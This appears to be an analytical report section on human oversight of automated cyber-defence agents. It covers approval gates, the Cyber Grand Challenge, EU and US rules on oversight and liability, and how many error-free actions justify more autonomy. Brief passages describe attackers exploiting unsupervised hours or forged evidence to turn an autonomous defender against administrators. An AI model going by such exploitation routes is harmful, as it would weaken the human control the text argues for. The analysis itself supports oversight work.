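Defensive research systems keep people involved much more often than offensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues classified five of 35 defensive agents as working at level 3, compared with 39 of 47 offensive agents. They also found 27 papers on agents that detect attacks but only six on agents that respond to them. They attribute the lack of fully autonomous response to the consequences of actions such as quarantining machines.

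Shahriar and colleagues report that 85.7% of the defensive agents retain an approval gate, compared with 17.0% of the offensive ones. They derived these percentages from the agents' levels, counting every agent below level 3 as having a gate, so the figures include agents that only make recommendations and have no action to approve. The figures also describe the authority researchers designed the agents to have, not the authority companies gave them. The survey covers agents built on language models, so it leaves out most of the game-theoretic defenders described earlier. Those defenders usually act without approval, but only in simulators and on emulated networks.

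Commercial products already take some disruptive actions by themselves. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Defender describes a feature that can cut a compromised device off from other protected devices and disable a user's account without approval. It acts when several signals together indicate an attack with high confidence. Analysts can reverse the action, and administrators can exclude particular devices and accounts. For malicious files, administrators choose whether Defender needs approval for all, some or no remediation, and Microsoft recommends full automation.

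Software from Darktrace, a British security company, can either wait for human confirmation before acting or act alone. Customers can set the mode by time of day, for example by requiring confirmation only in office hours. That makes sense if the reviewers are asleep at night, but an attacker could time an attack for the hours when the software acts without approval.

These products don't contradict the finding of Lohn and colleagues that nobody had deployed autonomous cyber defence by 2023, because the term can mean different things. Yazdinejad and colleagues treat machine-speed automation under predefined rules as current practice, and systems that independently choose among responses as largely conceptual or at an early stage. The product documentation describes detection followed by containment within limits the customer sets, not a strategy computed from a game. The products' use is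 therefore evidence that companies will accept automatic isolation, but not that an equilibrium strategy works on a live network.

### A contest without people

The Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016 is the clearest example of cyber defence without human involvement. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had seven computer systems compete to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair their own copies and exploit their rivals' copies. The rules barred the teams from intervening once the final began. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize.

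The systems also had to decide whether a repair was worth the disruption. Each program's score in a round was availability multiplied by security multiplied by success against rivals. Security counted as 2 if no rival had exploited the program and 1 if one had, and installing a repair took the program out of service for a round. Suppose a rival exploits a program every round until it is repaired, and the other two numbers otherwise stay at 1. Leaving the program alone earns 1 point a round, while repairing it earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round, so repairing it gives a higher total from the third round onward.

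A company can rarely calculate the value of a repair this precisely. DARPA's rules stated the penalty for an outage, and its referee checked every program in every round, so the systems didn't have to estimate the value of a working service. The programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with only seven system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the operating system. The network was isolated from the internet, the only opponents had agreed to take part, and a bad repair lost points but didn't disrupt any real services.

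The contest therefore showed that machines could attack, repair and weigh disruption for hours without help in an environment that people had closed off. It didn't test whether they could tell a clerk working late from an intruder. Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of fifteen. That result is too old to show what current software can do, but the differences between the contest and a working company remain.

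### What the law requires

Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so an automatic response with a working override could comply.

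Most automated cyber defence probably falls outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but recital 55 excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital guides interpretation and isn't binding, but this one is hard to reconcile with treating an ordinary intrusion-response system as a safety component.

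Because of the word "solely", a system that defends a waterworks might be high-risk if it also regulates the water pressure. A tool that looks for disloyal employees could fall under a different entry in the list, the one for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Its 2023 edition expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover automated network defence. Military defenders are still subject to the other rules on cyber operations.

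Yazdinejad and colleagues reviewed international principles from the G7, the OECD and the United Nations and found that they state values such as accountability but lack practical limits for defences that act at machine speed. Kang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about South Korea's AI law and security guidance.

An organisation still has to answer for damage its automated defender causes. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires the management of important organisations, including many hospitals and energy companies, to approve and oversee their cybersecurity measures, and managers can be held liable for infringements. The directive counts lost availability as an incident, so an organisation may have to report a needless automated shutdown that severely disrupts a service, with an early warning due within 24 hours.

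The software's manufacturer may be liable as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because defective software took the medication charts offline could claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its lost income, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

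Several companies may have contributed to the same outage. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Donald McFarlane, an executive at the security company Xcape, argues that liability should depend on control, causation, intent and duty of care, though this is his opinion and not a statement of the law. On that view, an operator that gives an agent powerful credentials and too little supervision would be responsible for negligent deployment, while a developer would remain responsible for foreseeable defects.

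SecODD offers a way to organise the evidence for such a dispute. It measures the deploying organisation's share of accountability as

L is the sum of α if the action was outside the permitted domain, β × (1 − P), and γ if the organisation breached the conditions for due care.

P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time, and the organisation or its regulator chooses the weights. With all three weights at 1 and P at 0.9, the mistaken ransomware response would score 1.1. The mass lockout would score at least 2 if P was zero, or 3 if the late escalation counts as a breach of the due-care conditions. Kang and colleagues stress that L doesn't calculate damages and that meeting their conditions gives no legal immunity. After an outage, it would still be useful to know whether anyone could have stopped it.

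### When a good record justifies more authority

Many proposals would give an automated defender more authority as it proves reliable. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* recommends starting with tightly limited actions and expanding them as confidence grows, and *The Security Autonomy Matrix* takes the same approach. This is sensible, but a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than most people would expect.

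Suppose software has isolated n machines without one harmful error. If its true error rate were p and the actions were independent, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Isolations without a harmful error | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at ten a day |
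|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years |

One harmful error in n isolations raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the error occurs in the first 300 isolations, the software would need about 175 more isolations without another harmful error to bring the bound back to 1%.

The formula assumes that actions are independent, but isolations often aren't. If the 300 isolations happened in three outbreaks of 100 machines each, the organisation may have seen only three independent decisions, in which case the upper bound is 63%. The formula also assumes that staff notice every error. If they recognise only half of the needless isolations, the bound for 300 actions with no noticed errors doubles to 2%.

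The required length of the record depends on the action. In the table of five actions, the software may isolate a workstation at a belief of 0.30, so isolation is worthwhile on average if fewer than 70% of isolations are needless. Three independent isolations without an error are enough to put the upper bound below that. Now suppose a needless plant shutdown does 99 times as much harm as a needed one prevents. Fewer than 1% of shutdowns may then be needless, and establishing that takes 299 error-free shutdowns, or about three centuries at one a year. A good record can therefore justify automating frequent actions that do little harm when needless fairly quickly, but it can't realistically do so for rare actions that do a lot. Rehearsals on a digital twin could supply more cases, although the earlier doubts about how faithfully a twin copies the real network still apply.

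The bound also stops applying when conditions change. If engineers update the detector every month and the software isolates ten machines a day, each version has a record of at most about 300 isolations, and the bound never gets much below 1%. Some updates won't affect the defender's decisions, so engineers may reasonably carry the old record over, but they have to judge when to do so, because the formula doesn't cover it. The expiry dates and triggers in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* at least require someone to make that judgement.

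Giving the software more authority on the strength of its record can change how attackers behave. While an analyst must approve every revocation of an administrator's account, an attacker may gain little by forging evidence against the administrator. Once the software can revoke the account alone, the same forgery can lock out the person most likely to stop the attack. The software's clean record comes from a period when attackers had less reason to try this, so the organisation should start a new record for that action when it widens the software's authority, and keep requiring an analyst's approval for other administrators' accounts until the new record is long enough.
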